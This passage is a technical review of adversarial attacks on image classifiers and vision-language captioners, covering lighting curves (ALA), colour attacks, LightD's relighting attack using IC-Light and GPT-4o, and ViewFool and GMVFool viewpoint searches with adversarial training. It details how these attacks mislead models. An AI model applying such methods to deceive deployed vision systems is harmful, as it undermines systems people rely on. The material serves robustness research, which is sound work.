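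$$F(x) = \frac{T}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i}\left(\theta_t\Big(x-\frac{t-1}{T}\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\frac{\theta_i}{T}\right)$$

The slope of piece t is Tθₜ divided by the sum of all the θ, where T is the number of pieces, so equal θ values leave the picture unchanged. With four pieces and θ = (2, 1, 1, 0), a lightness of 0.25 becomes 0.5, a lightness of 0.5 becomes 0.75, and everything above 0.75 turns pure white. The attack itself uses 64 pieces and 100 gradient steps. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes an earlier attack, ACE, that adjusts colours with a similar curve.

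In the basic version every θ is positive, so the curve always rises and a pixel that was lighter than another stays lighter. That version failed too often, so Huang and colleagues loosened it by allowing negative values, which let the curve fall. With θ = (2, 1, −1, 2), for example, a pixel at 0.75 moves to 0.5, while one at 0.5 moves to 0.75. They also start the search from random values between −0.2 and 0.8 instead of from the unchanged picture.

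The looser attack produced burnt-out areas and large patches of a single brightness, which two added constraints are meant to prevent. The range constraint keeps lightness between the darkest and lightest values in the original. A misty photograph with values from 0.25 to 0.75 cannot gain black shadows or white highlights, but the constraint barely restricts a photograph that already contains a black shoe and a white window. The distribution constraint rewards a large average |θ|, with a weight of 0.3, to stop neighbouring brightness levels from merging.

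The printed objective for this second constraint has the same kind of sign problem as Liu and colleagues' preprint. It subtracts the average |θ| from a sum to be maximised, which rewards flat pieces. The sign is right in Huang and colleagues' algorithm, which pairs the term with a loss that attackers minimise. Even with the right sign, doubling every θ doubles the reward without changing the picture, because the formula divides by the sum of the θ. A penalty on the slopes themselves would avoid this problem.

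### What ALA's constraints cost

Huang and colleagues measured the attack with and without its constraints, which Liu and colleagues did not do. Huang's team attacked the ResNet50 classifier on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, then tried the same pictures on three other networks.

| Version | Success on ResNet50 | Success on the other three | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic curve | 84.3% | 12–24% | 0.072 | 28.0 |
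| Basic curve, both constraints | 74.0% | 7–14% | 0.039 | 25.6 |
| Loosened curve, no constraints | 99.0% | 45–65% | 0.195 | 38.3 |
| Loosened curve, both constraints | 97.5% | 29–44% | 0.124 | 28.6 |

On the loosened curve, the constraints lowered LPIPS by about a third. They reduced attack success by only 1.5 points against ResNet50, the attacked network, but by 16 to 22 points against the other networks, a loss that a test on ResNet50 alone would have missed.

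On the basic curve, the range constraint caused nearly all of the effect. By itself it lowered success to 73.7%, while the distribution constraint left it at 83.7%. Huang and colleagues designed the distribution constraint to fix the loosened curve but did not test it alone there, so its separate effect on that curve is unknown.

ALA imitates light only loosely, because a pixel's new lightness depends on its old lightness and not on its position. Two equally bright patches on opposite walls always change by the same amount, so the attack cannot represent a lamp on one side of the room. Huang and colleagues still tested it with real lamps. For each of 50 objects, they attacked a photograph with a 16-piece curve, arranged lights to resemble the result and took a new photograph. The attack succeeded in 80% of cases. They report no trial with lamps rearranged arbitrarily, and such arrangements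 might also have misled the model.

### Colours that suit the object

ALA applies the same rules to a face and a wall. Treating such things differently mattered more for the colour attacks of the same period, because people know what colour grass and skin should be.

The oldest attack that Yang and colleagues compare against makes no such distinction. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) shifts the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another, keeps brightness fixed, and repeats this up to 1,000 times, until the model misclassifies the image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, this lowered one network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. A person must still see the same object in the altered image x′ as in the original x, which the paper writes as Ω(x′) = Ω(x), with Ω representing human vision. No program can compute Ω,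 so fixed brightness serves as a substitute. Yang and colleagues include the same condition in LightD's objective, where it also needs a substitute.

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) limits colour changes according to the picture's content. A segmentation network first labels the regions. People keep their original colours. Vegetation may take only greens and yellows, while water and sky may take only colours on the green and blue sides of Lab's two colour scales. Walls, curtains and everything else may take any colour. These limits apply at every trial and reduce the attack's success only slightly, from 94.8% to 91.7% against ResNet50 on ImageNet. The method's weakness is its reliance on segmentation. Huang and colleagues note that if the network splits a sea into two regions, the water may come out in two colours.

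A trained generator can also help keep the colours plausible. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) uses a colourisation model, which produces smooth colours that follow the edges of objects. When the target label was "golf cart", the whole picture took on a green tint, like the grass in most golf-cart photographs. The colours were smooth, but the attack had still exploited the classifier's association between green and golf carts.

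Of the remaining comparison attacks, *EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2019) leaves colour alone and exaggerates fine detail in the lightness channel. Jadena, from *Can You Spot the Chameleon?* (2020), adjusts exposure locally and adds noise, originally to hide the object that several pictures share. AdvCF uses gradients to tune a simple colour filter. *SCOOTER* (2025) later tested several colour attacks with human participants.

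### A plain gradient in place of a background

Like Liu and colleagues' attack, LightD uses the relighting model IC-Light. Yang and colleagues found that both of IC-Light's standard modes, one guided by a text description and the other by a background photograph, tend to change the scene as well as the light, especially behind the main object. Such scene changes would invalidate a test on captions.

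LightD gives IC-Light's background mode a plain image that fades from one colour to another. This image sets the colour and direction of the light but contains no scene details, such as a beach or a window, for the model to copy. LightD prepares the image in three steps.

1. GPT-4o examines the photograph and picks a start colour, an end colour and a lighting direction from fixed lists.
2. A simple drawing function G produces the light image L = G(c_s, c_e, d, w) from the two colours, the direction d and a weight w, which sets how much of the image the start colour fills.
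3. IC-Light redraws the photograph I under that light, which gives R = M(L, I).

Yang and colleagues say that the relit pictures differ from the originals only in illumination. They support this with examples but did not run an identity control.

LightD says in its main text that GPT-4o's choice helps the picture match what people usually see. But its prompt tells GPT-4o to consider how light could make objects hard to tell apart, suggests dark colours such as black, and asks for a combination that will "effectively obscure the details in the image". Unlike ColorFool, which uses knowledge of the scene to rule out strange colours, the prompt uses it to find harmful ones, so a light that suits the scene would be a side effect.

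### First the settings, then the pixels

The attack then uses gradients to improve this starting light. The first stage adjusts the two colours and the weight w (seven numbers if each colour has three channels) and keeps the direction GPT-4o chose. The result is still a plain fade between two colours, which someone could roughly reproduce with coloured lamps.

The second stage adjusts the light image pixel by pixel. A 512 × 512 image has 786,432 values to change, and the update rule as printed sets no limit on how far they may move from the original fade. The light image can therefore acquire fine patterns that no lamp would cast. IC-Light may smooth these out or pass some of them on to the photograph. If it passes them on, the method would resemble an ordinary noise attack applied through a relighting model. Blurring the final light image and relighting the photograph again would help show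 which happens, but Yang and colleagues report no such test.

At each step of this stage, the attack resizes the light image to five resolutions, relights the photograph with each, and follows the sum of the gradients. This reduces the influence of patterns that work at only one resolution. The method comes from an earlier attack that used it for diversity, but it only varies copies of one light image. Each run still ends with a single light, and nothing prevents runs on different photographs from ending with similar ones, so it isn't a diversity constraint in the sense used here.

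### Holding still the vector that the target reads

LightD's objective adds two terms:

$$J = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(R), T\big) + \cos\big(h(R), h(I)\big)$$

The first term is the target model's loss, which grows as the correct text T becomes less likely for the relit picture R. The second is the cosine similarity between CLIP ViT-B/32's vectors for the relit and original pictures. Yang and colleagues call this term a "cosine similarity loss" and maximise it. This works only if the term is the similarity itself rather than 1 minus the similarity, which is how some loss functions define it.

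CLIP was trained to match pictures with texts, so its vector mainly records what a caption might mention. The second term therefore favours images with the same subject matter, such as a brown dog on a lawn, and depends less on where each shadow falls. For relighting, this is an advantage over LPIPS, which penalises the change of light itself. But CLIP similarity does not measure naturalness either. An image of the dog with shadows pointing in two directions can still score high, because the same caption would fit it.

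The term is also weak because no weight scales it up. If the attack lowers the probability of each correct word from 50% to 5%, the average loss per word rises by 2.3. Losing all resemblance to the original, as CLIP measures it, takes the cosine from 1 to 0 and lowers the objective by only 1.

With CLIPCap as the target, the two terms conflict directly. *ClipCap* (2021) describes a captioner that takes the vector from a CLIP image encoder, converts it into a series of word-like vectors and passes them to the language model GPT-2. Everything GPT-2 receives about the picture comes through that one vector. If the target and the penalty use the same encoder, the first term can succeed only by moving the vector that the second term is meant to hold in place. A perfect score on the second term would leave the vector's direction, and so most likely the caption, unchanged. Yang and colleagues don't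 say which CLIP version their CLIPCap uses, but related versions would produce a milder conflict.

An attack can still succeed when the similarity is kept high. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, and the search can move the vector that far in the direction that disturbs the caption most. A plausible sunset might move it just as far in a harmless direction. The penalty would be the same for both changes, so in this case it favours efficient attacks over natural ones.

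In practice, the conflict did not protect CLIPCap. The attack lowered its score on CIDEr, a measure of how well captions match human-written ones, by 81%, compared with 63% for BLIP and 39% for BLIP2, two other vision-language models. CLIPCap was also the most fragile of the three under random hue shifts, so its large drop may have little to do with the penalty. Yang and colleagues don't report a run without the CLIP term, which is the only way to show how much the term weakens the attack or how much naturalness it preserves. An encoder unrelated to the target model would be a better way to measure naturalness.

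### Most of the strength comes from the freer stage

Yang and colleagues tested the stages separately on BLIP2, with 1,000 COCO photographs. A lower CIDEr score means a stronger attack.

| Version | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 1.330 |
| Light settings only | 1.136 |
| Light image only | 0.868 |
| Both stages | 0.811 |

The pixel stage alone produced 89% of the full attack's drop in score, and the settings alone produced 37%. When the pixels can change, adjusting the settings first lowers the score by only another 0.057. Resizing the light image matters more, since the full attack lowered the score only to 0.954 when it used one copy of the image instead of five.

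The less physical stage therefore provides most of the attack's strength. This table has no naturalness score, so we can't tell whether the settings-only pictures looked more natural. A developer would need that comparison to choose between a weaker attack with realistic light and a stronger one with arbitrary patterns.

The second row also gives a rough idea of how much damage the relighting model does by itself, which the missing identity control would have measured. Redrawing the photograph, applying GPT-4o's light and searching over the settings together lowered the score by 0.194. The relighting model's own damage is probably smaller than that, so most of the full drop must come from the search over pixels. In Liu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, random lamps caused about half the damage or more on three of the four encoders.

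GPT-4o's contribution is small. The full attack reached a CIDEr of 0.811 and a NIQE of 8.352 when it started from GPT-4o's colours, compared with 0.829 and 8.475 from random colours. The CIDEr gap of 0.018 is about 3% of the total drop, and Yang and colleagues give no margin of error. They also judge from examples that the GPT-4o pictures look better. Nothing keeps the search close to its starting colours, so a good start does not constrain the result. To preserve the initial choice, the attack would have to limit how far the colours and pixels may move, much as ColorFool enforces its colour ranges at every trial.

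### LightD and its predecessors

The next table gives CIDEr scores on COCO for each target, and NIQE scores for the images made to attack CLIPCap. "Hue shift" is Hosseini and Poovendran's attack. Yang and colleagues adapted all six older attacks, which mostly targeted classifiers, by giving them LightD's objective.

| Attack | CLIPCap | BLIP | BLIP2 | NIQE (CLIPCap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.094 | 1.355 | 1.330 | 9.5 |
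| Hue shift | 0.463 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 9.5 |
| ColorFool | 0.590 | 0.961 | 0.979 | 9.7 |
| AdvCF | 0.390 | 0.886 | 0.850 | 9.8 |
| EdgeFool | 0.200 | 0.619 | 0.899 | 20.0 |
| ALA | 0.839 | 1.251 | 1.178 | 9.8 |
| Jadena | 0.582 | 1.021 | 0.927 | 20.4 |
| LightD | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.811 | 8.7 |

LightD is clearly the strongest attack on BLIP. On CLIPCap it roughly equals EdgeFool, and on BLIP2 it barely beats a random hue shift with two adjustable numbers. The results for question answering are similar. On COCO, BLIP2's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 40.3% under LightD and to 42.9% under the hue shift. On DAQUAR, a second set of questions, the hue shift lowered accuracy more. Both attacks can change the right answer to a question about colour, so some answers counted as wrong may be correct for the altered image.

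ALA, the most restricted of the lighting attacks, is also the weakest in every column. The claim that LightD is better than the hue shift and EdgeFool therefore depends largely on naturalness, which Yang and colleagues assess with example pictures and NIQE.

### When attacked pictures score better than photographs

*Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of NIQE, that a lower score means a more natural-looking picture. LightD's results are hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

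| Target and task | Unaltered | LightD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap, COCO captions | 9.530 | 8.650 |
| BLIP2, COCO captions | 9.516 | 8.352 |
| BLIP, COCO captions | 5.788 | 9.783 |
| BLIP, Flickr30K captions | 5.621 | 9.823 |
| BLIP, Flickr8K captions | 5.635 | 5.926 |
| BLIP, COCO questions | 5.788 | 5.720 |

Taken literally, the first two rows mean that the attack made ordinary photographs more natural, the next two that it badly damaged them, and the last two that it hardly changed them.

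The unaltered photographs don't depend on the target model, yet they score about 5.7 with BLIP and between 9.4 and 10.1 with the other two captioners. Image size is a likely cause. *KonX* (2022) reports that scaling a picture affects both human judgements and the predictions of quality models, and each target may have received its pictures at a different size. A size mismatch between the unaltered and attacked pictures could also explain most of the jump to 9.8 on BLIP, but not all of it, since LightD's pictures for the other captioners scored between 8.2 and 8.7. Until someone scores both sets at the same size, the BLIP figures are poor evidence that the attack makes pictures look unnatural.

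Even at equal size, a lower NIQE score than the originals would not show that the pictures look more natural than photographs. Everyday photographs contain sensor noise, compression marks and busy textures. A diffusion model that redraws the picture may smooth these away, bringing the picture closer to NIQE's reference photographs even if it also blurs a face. *Barriers towards no-reference metrics application to compressed video quality analysis* (2019) found that NIQE gave worse scores to detailed textures such as grass and sand. In its comparison, based on 22,542 answers from 473 viewers, NIQE scores also matched viewers' judgments less closely than those of any other measure tested. Although the study tested compressed videos rather than relit photographs, an attack that smears grass could benefit from the same bias.

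In Huang and colleagues' results, visible noise scored as more natural on NIQE than invisible noise. Noise too faint for people to see scored about 47, while stronger noise that a careful viewer could find scored 30 to 32. ALA's pictures scored about 29. These scores are several times higher than Yang and colleagues', so figures from the two papers are not comparable.

NIMA, a quality score from a network trained on people's ratings of photographs, had a similar problem in the ColorFool study. Unaltered ImageNet photographs scored 5.23 (higher is better), and ColorFool's pictures scored 5.24. The version without colour limits also scored 5.24, although Shamsabadi and colleagues describe its colours as unrealistic.

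NIQE can still detect coarse damage to texture. EdgeFool and Jadena more than doubled the NIQE score of the CLIPCap photographs, which fits their exaggerated detail and added noise. A fairer comparison for a relighting attack would keep the image size fixed and include a random baseline, but people would still have to judge whether the light looks believable.

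## Searching for misleading camera positions without settling on one

Both relighting attacks can settle on a single arrangement of light. A single camera position is even less useful, because nobody can put a real camera at exactly the spot a search has found. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches for a distribution of viewpoints that mislead ordinary image classifiers, and adds a reward for keeping that distribution wide. It moves only the camera and leaves the object unchanged.

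### An object stored in a network

A relighting model can work from one photograph, but a picture of the front of a chair contains no view of its back. ViewFool starts from 100 pictures that show an object from different sides, and trains a neural radiance field (NeRF) on them. A NeRF is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour c and a density τ. The density is close to zero in empty air and high where there is something solid. For each pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera into the scene, samples points along it and blends their colours:

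$$\hat C=\sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i,\qquad \alpha_i=1-e^{-\tau_i\delta_i},\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\tau_j\delta_j\Big)$$

Here δᵢ is the distance to the next point, αᵢ is the share of light that this stretch of the ray blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that gets through everything in front of it. If the first stretch is grey and blocks 20% of the light, and the second is red and blocks the rest, the pixel comes out 20% grey and 80% red. Training reduces the squared difference between these computed colours and the pixels of the real pictures. The trained network can render the object from positions where nobody took a picture.

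The quality of these copies varied across Dong and colleagues' 100 test objects. The peak signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 24 decibels for a typewriter keyboard to 43 for a letter opener, so the keyboard's copy had about eighty times the squared error.

Six numbers describe the camera. Three are angles, with ψ running from −180° to 180°, θ from −30° to 30° and φ from 20° to 160°. The other three shift the camera by up to 0.5, 1 and 0.5 units in either direction along the three axes. As in the lighting attack, a tanh conversion, v = a·tanh(u) + b, keeps the values within these ranges. The ranges are the only consistency constraint, and Dong and colleagues chose them to keep the object recognisable to people. The search cannot alter the object's shape or colours, so it needs no penalty to keep the image close to an original picture.

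### Why an average loss collapses

Suppose the search only maximised the average loss over a distribution p(v) of viewpoints. An average can never exceed the largest value that goes into it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}[L(v)] \;\le\; \max_v L(v)$$

The distribution with the highest average loss puts all its weight on the worst view, even if many other views also mislead the model. For example, if the worst view has a loss of 5 and its neighbour has a loss of 4, splitting the weight evenly between them gives an average of 4.5, and moving it all to the worst view raises the average to 5.

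ViewFool prevents this with an entropic regulariser:

$$\max_{p(v)}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(v)}[L(v)] + \lambda\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}[\log p(v)]$$

H is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the distribution spreads out. For a Gaussian over one parameter with standard deviation s, H equals ½ log(2πe s²), so each doubling of s adds about 0.69.

One parameter is enough to show how the two terms balance. Let the loss fall away from the worst view v\* as L(v) = L₀ − (c/2)(v − v\*)², where a larger c means a sharper fall. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the objective becomes

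$$J(m,s) = L_0 - \frac{c}{2}\Big((m-v^*)^2 + s^2\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log(2\pi e\,s^2)$$

The best mean is v\*. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives −cs + λ/s = 0, so the best variance is s² = λ/c. With c = 0.01 per square degree, λ = 1 gives a spread of 10 degrees, λ = 0.01 gives 1 degree, and λ = 0 gives a single point. The spread lowers the average loss by cs²/2, which equals λ/2 for any c.

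The regulariser also affects which weak spot the search favours. At its best spread, a weak spot has an objective value of L₀ + (λ/2) log(2πλ/c), so a broad spot, with a small c, scores higher than a narrow one with the same peak loss. If one spot's c is a hundred times larger than another's, its peak loss must be more than 2.3λ higher for the search to favour it. That difference is large at λ = 1. At λ = 0.01, the value that Dong and colleagues used in most experiments, it is only 0.023 and will seldom affect the choice unless the peak losses are nearly equal.

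### Estimating the direction from samples

NeRF rendering is differentiable, but Dong and colleagues calculated that backpropagating through one 400 × 400-pixel image takes more than 300 GB of GPU memory, so they use natural evolution strategies (NES) instead. Like CMA-ES, NES needs only the loss of each rendered image. It adjusts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian over the unconstrained variables u.

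1. Draw 50 sets of standard Gaussian numbers ε and compute u = μ + σε for each.
2. Convert every u to a permitted viewpoint, render the picture and record its loss L.
3. Move μ along the average of L·σε.
4. Change σ in proportion to the average of L·σ(ε² − 1)/2.
5. Add the gradients of the entropy term, which have an exact formula.

The third step moves the centre towards draws with a high loss. For example, with σ = 10, if a draw at ε = 1 has a loss of 3 and a draw at ε = −1 has a loss of 1, the average of σ × ε × loss is (30 − 10)/2 = 10, so the centre moves to the positive side. The fourth step widens the distribution when high losses lie more than one σ from the centre and narrows it when they lie closer. Unlike CMA-ES, ViewFool does not learn how the parameters vary together, so its distribution can stretch only along the six axes. Training the NeRF takes six and a half hours on one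 graphics card, and a run of 100 rounds then renders 5,000 pictures in about four and a half hours.

The attack has to reward the entropy of the viewpoint v, not of u. If it rewarded the entropy of u, it could raise σ without limit, and tanh would then map nearly every draw close to an end of its range. The entropy of v includes the term log(1 − tanh²u), which falls steeply near the ends and counteracts this.

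In the paper's main text, the entropy term in the update for σ has a minus sign, which would narrow the distribution. The appendix derives a plus sign, and the measured spreads grow with λ, so the program must have used the plus. The update also combines a natural gradient of the loss, which includes a rescaling by σ², with a plain gradient of the entropy. In the one-parameter example (leaving out tanh), the two balance at s⁴ = 2λ/c instead of s² = λ/c. A hundredfold increase in λ would then widen the spread about threefold instead of tenfold.

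### What the entropy weight cost

Dong and colleagues tested different values of λ against the classifier ResNet-50, using 100 computer models of rigid objects. In the table, "draws" means random viewpoints from the learned distribution, and "centre" means the single viewpoint in its middle.

| λ | Success, draws | Success, centre | Spread in ψ | Spread in θ | Spread in φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
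| 0 | 92.0% | 96% | 4.6° | 1.7° | 2.5° |
| 0.0001 | 90.7% | 97% | 6.8° | 2.1° | 3.4° |
| 0.001 | 90.6% | 98% | 15.7° | 3.4° | 6.6° |
| 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 21.6° | 3.4° | 7.5° |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | 98% | 22.2° | 3.6° | 8.0° |
| 1 | 77.0% | 92% | 23.9° | 4.2° | 9.2° |

As λ rose to 0.1, the spread in ψ grew almost fivefold, while the success rate among sampled viewpoints fell by only three points. Success at the centre of the distribution rose from 96% to 98%, but that is a difference of two objects in a single run. The wider distributions also transferred better to other models. λ = 0.01 beat λ = 0 on all nine other networks, by 1.4 to 6.1 points, when the viewpoints were found against ResNet-50, and on six of nine when they were found against the transformer ViT-B/16. ALA's constraints, in contrast, reduced transfer to other models.

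The spreads do not follow the formula closely. They are above zero at λ = 0, presumably because 100 rounds end before the collapse is complete, and they hardly grow as λ rises from 0.01 to 1. At λ = 1, all six parameters have spreads of 13 or 14% of half their permitted range, although the classifier is unlikely to be equally sensitive to all six. The number of rounds is more likely to be limiting the spreads than the balance between loss and entropy, since ViewFool's step rule, Adam, takes steps of similar size for every parameter. A longer run at λ = 1 might therefore produce wider spreads and a lower success rate than the table suggests.

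A random baseline helps separate the effect of the search from that of unfamiliar angles. ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of the pictures used to train the NeRFs, 54% of renderings from random viewpoints within the same ranges, and 89% of those from ViewFool's distribution at λ = 0.01. Random viewpoints raised the error rate by about 35 percentage points, including any errors caused by NeRF rendering, and the search added about 35 more. The random and ViewFool figures both average over 100 draws per object, so the comparison is fair.

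### Camera error and rendering faults

When a viewpoint lies in the middle of a broad weak region, images taken a few degrees away still mislead the model. Dong and colleagues tested this by randomly moving the camera by up to 10% of each parameter's range, or 36° in ψ. The attack's success rate stayed higher with λ = 0.01 than with λ = 0.

They also expected spread to protect against faults in the NeRF. A blurred patch that misleads the classifier from one angle will usually look different from the next, so it is unlikely to cause a whole region of misleading views. This argument applies only to faults that change with the angle. If the NeRF has lost a thin handle, the handle is missing from all the nearby views.

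The test objects were computer models, so the team could render each original from the same camera position and compare it with the NeRF picture. With the regulariser (λ = 0.01), ResNet-50 misclassified the NeRF picture of 98 objects and the original render of 91. Without it (λ = 0), the counts were 96 and 87. The regulariser narrowed the gap more for ViT-B/16, where the counts were 92 and 88 with it and 91 and 77 without it. When the camera could shift but not turn, the gap was slightly wider with the regulariser on both networks. The benefit is clear for ViT-B/16 with rotation and uncertain in the other cases.

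To test real objects, Dong and colleagues took 100 phone photos of each of eight objects and trained a NeRF on each set. After the search, they filmed each object from camera positions around the centre of the distribution and classified 100 frames.

| Object | Frames misread by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Warplane 1 | 100% |
| Warplane 2 | 81% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
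| Shoe | 100% |
| Orange | 0% |
| French loaf | 99% |

The attack probably failed on the orange because an orange looks much the same from every side. The eight objects were on white paper, but the attack also worked on four others in ordinary surroundings, including a street sign and a traffic light outdoors. These tests show that misleading viewpoints exist outside the renderer, which none of the diffusion-based lighting results could show. Neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical, so the sample is eight objects rather than 800 pictures. The tests also do not measure how much the search contributed, because Dong and colleagues report no videos from randomly chosen positions. Random viewpoints misled the same network more than half the time in simulation and would probably have misled it on some of these objects too.

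### Unusual views and hidden objects

A real camera can take a picture from any of these positions, but people might not be able to name the object in it. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) separates uncommon viewpoints from accidental ones, such as a view of a painting from its edge, which hide the object's structure. An error on an uncommon view is a weakness of the model, but an accidental view may contain too little information to identify the object. ViewFool's loss rises in both cases, so only the six ranges steer the search away from accidental views.

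Dong and colleagues judged from the pictures that people could easily recognise the objects, many of which appear upside down or from directly above, but they report no test with participants. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that people recognise such objects very well when they have time, but do no better than deep networks when the picture appears only briefly. Whether people can recognise an object from a given view therefore depends on how long they can look.

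### Several weak regions

The entropic regulariser widens one cloud of viewpoints, but one cloud may not be enough. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, mapped ResNet-50's loss over two camera angles and found several separate regions of high loss. Suppose a chair misleads the model from the left, at ψ = −90°, and from the right, at 90°, but not from the front. A single Gaussian must either cover one side or stretch across both and include the harmless front views. With the spreads in the table above, it will cover only one side. The tanh conversion also splits any high-loss region directly behind the object, because −180° and 180° are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the search range.

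This limit comes from the Gaussian shape and not from the entropy term. If p could take any shape, the best solution would be

$$p(v) \propto \exp\big(L(v)/\lambda\big)$$

which covers every weak region and gives more weight to those with a higher loss. For the quadratic loss in the earlier example, this is exactly the Gaussian with variance λ/c.

Ruan and colleagues' attack, GMVFool, comes closer to that solution by using a mixture of K Gaussians. Each Gaussian has its own centre, spread and weight ω, the probability that the next viewpoint comes from it. The attack learns all three with NES. It also replaces the original NeRF with a faster version, Instant-NGP, and takes 3 minutes per object, compared with ViewFool's 8 hours on the same type of graphics card. The table gives success among random draws and the reported entropy. Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, so only the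 differences matter.

| Method | ResNet-50: success | Entropy | Swin-B: success | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints | 64.1% | – | 19.9% | – |
| ViewFool | 91.5% | −10.14 | 73.9% | −10.71 |
| GMVFool, K = 1 | 92.1% | −10.17 | 74.0% | −10.62 |
| GMVFool, K = 3 | 89.2% | −3.75 | 72.5% | −4.05 |
| GMVFool, K = 5 | 91.6% | −0.69 | 70.2% | −1.07 |

Going from one component to five lowered the success rate by half a percentage point on ResNet-50 and by about four points on the transformer Swin-B. The case for searching is also clearer on Swin-B, because random viewpoints misled it only a fifth of the time.

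### Whether the components stay apart

The entropy of the whole mixture would reward separate components, but only slightly. Five equally weighted components that don't overlap have an entropy log 5 ≈ 1.61 higher than five that coincide. At λ = 0.01 this adds 0.016 to the objective, so a small difference in loss between two weak regions would outweigh it.

The update that Ruan and colleagues print omits even this small reward. Its entropy gradient for each component's centre and spread depends only on that centre and spread, not on the distance to other components. These formulas correspond to the joint entropy of a viewpoint and the label of the component that produced it. By that measure, two identical components count as diverse because their labels differ, even though they produce the same pictures. Liu and colleagues' distance penalty pushes lamps apart when they come close, but GMVFool's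 components end up in different places only if they start where the gradient leads to different weak regions.

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the paper, acknowledges that "redundant components will overlap or degrade" when an object has few weak regions. The team regards this as useful adaptation, with K as an upper limit on diversity. That is sensible for an object like the orange, but when components coincide, the user cannot tell whether the object has only one weak region or whether several components converged on the same one and missed the rest. Restarting the search from other positions would help distinguish the two cases.

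The reported entropies don't show whether the components separated either. If the components kept their widths, three could add at most log 3 = 1.10 to the entropy of one, and five could add at most 1.61. On ResNet-50 the reported increases are 6.4 and 9.5. If these figures are for the entropy of the mixture, most of the increase must come from the components widening, by a factor of about 2.4 per parameter for K = 3 and 3.7 for K = 5. The plots and example pictures are better evidence of separation. With K = 5 the learned distributions have more peaks than ViewFool's, and the pictures show objects from clearly different sides.

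### Training on the viewpoints found

Varied viewpoints matter most for repairing a classifier. In viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), Ruan and colleagues alternate between searching for bad viewpoints and training the classifier on pictures from them, mixed with ordinary photographs. They built IM3D, a collection of 1,000 computer models of objects in 100 classes, and kept a tenth of the objects for testing. To save time, they update the viewpoints of only one object per class in each pass.

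The viewpoints became less varied during training despite the entropy term, so about half the time the team rendered an object's training picture from a viewpoint found for another object of the same class. This works because similar objects tend to be misclassified from similar angles, as the team's maps of four sofas show.

The next table gives the accuracy of the trained classifiers under each attack. "Common views" are angles that often appear in ImageNet photographs of a given class.

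| Extra training pictures | ResNet-50, ViewFool | ResNet-50, GMVFool | ViT-B/16, ViewFool | ViT-B/16, GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 9.0% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Common views | 16.5% | 19.3% | 43.3% | 46.5% |
| Random views | 34.8% | 33.5% | 62.0% | 67.3% |
| Found by ViewFool | 55.1% | 58.8% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Found by GMVFool | 59.8% | 59.6% | 82.8% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs barely changed. Random views added 25 to 38 points, and ViewFool's views added another 15 to 25. Replacing ViewFool's single Gaussian with the mixture added 0.9 to 4.7 points. Diversity therefore helped, but far less than searching for misleading views. With 100 test objects, a gain of one point is small.

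Ruan and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, meaning that a network trained on ViewFool's views learns to resist that particular attack. The table does not fit this well, because both ViewFool-trained networks did worse against ViewFool than against GMVFool, which they had not been trained on. A simpler explanation is that training on one cloud per object left some weak regions uncovered, and a new ViewFool search could concentrate on one of them.

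The gains were much smaller on photographs of real objects. On five categories from Objectron, a collection of everyday object videos, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by between 0.5 points for shoes and 5.5 for cameras. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. These photographs do not show worst-case viewpoints, so there were fewer viewpoint errors to correct, but part of the 50-point gain on rendered objects may also come from familiarity with the renderer and with synthetic objects. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) had warned that adding training pictures is difficult because it requires either a very large number of photographs or many high-quality 3D models.

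### Two benchmarks and their age

Running a new search for every classifier takes a lot of computation, so both teams also published fixed collections of misleading views. ImageNet-V contains 10,000 pictures of Dong and colleagues' 100 objects on white backgrounds, from viewpoints found by attacking ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70 to 80% on natural viewpoints, and none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Its successor, ImageNet-V+, has about 100,000 pictures of the 1,000 IM3D objects, from viewpoints found by attacking ViT-B/16. The best standard classifier scored 29.4% on it. A fixed collection measures how well views found by attacking one model mislead another, and those views can be much less misleading than the worst ones for the new model.

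VIAT raised ViT-B/16's score on ImageNet-V+ from 11.8% to 75.5% and Swin-B's from 24.0% to 79.3%. But VIAT trains on nine-tenths of IM3D, so most of the objects in this test were also in the training set. The smaller rise on ImageNet-V, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ResNet-50, is a better guide to how VIAT performs on new objects.

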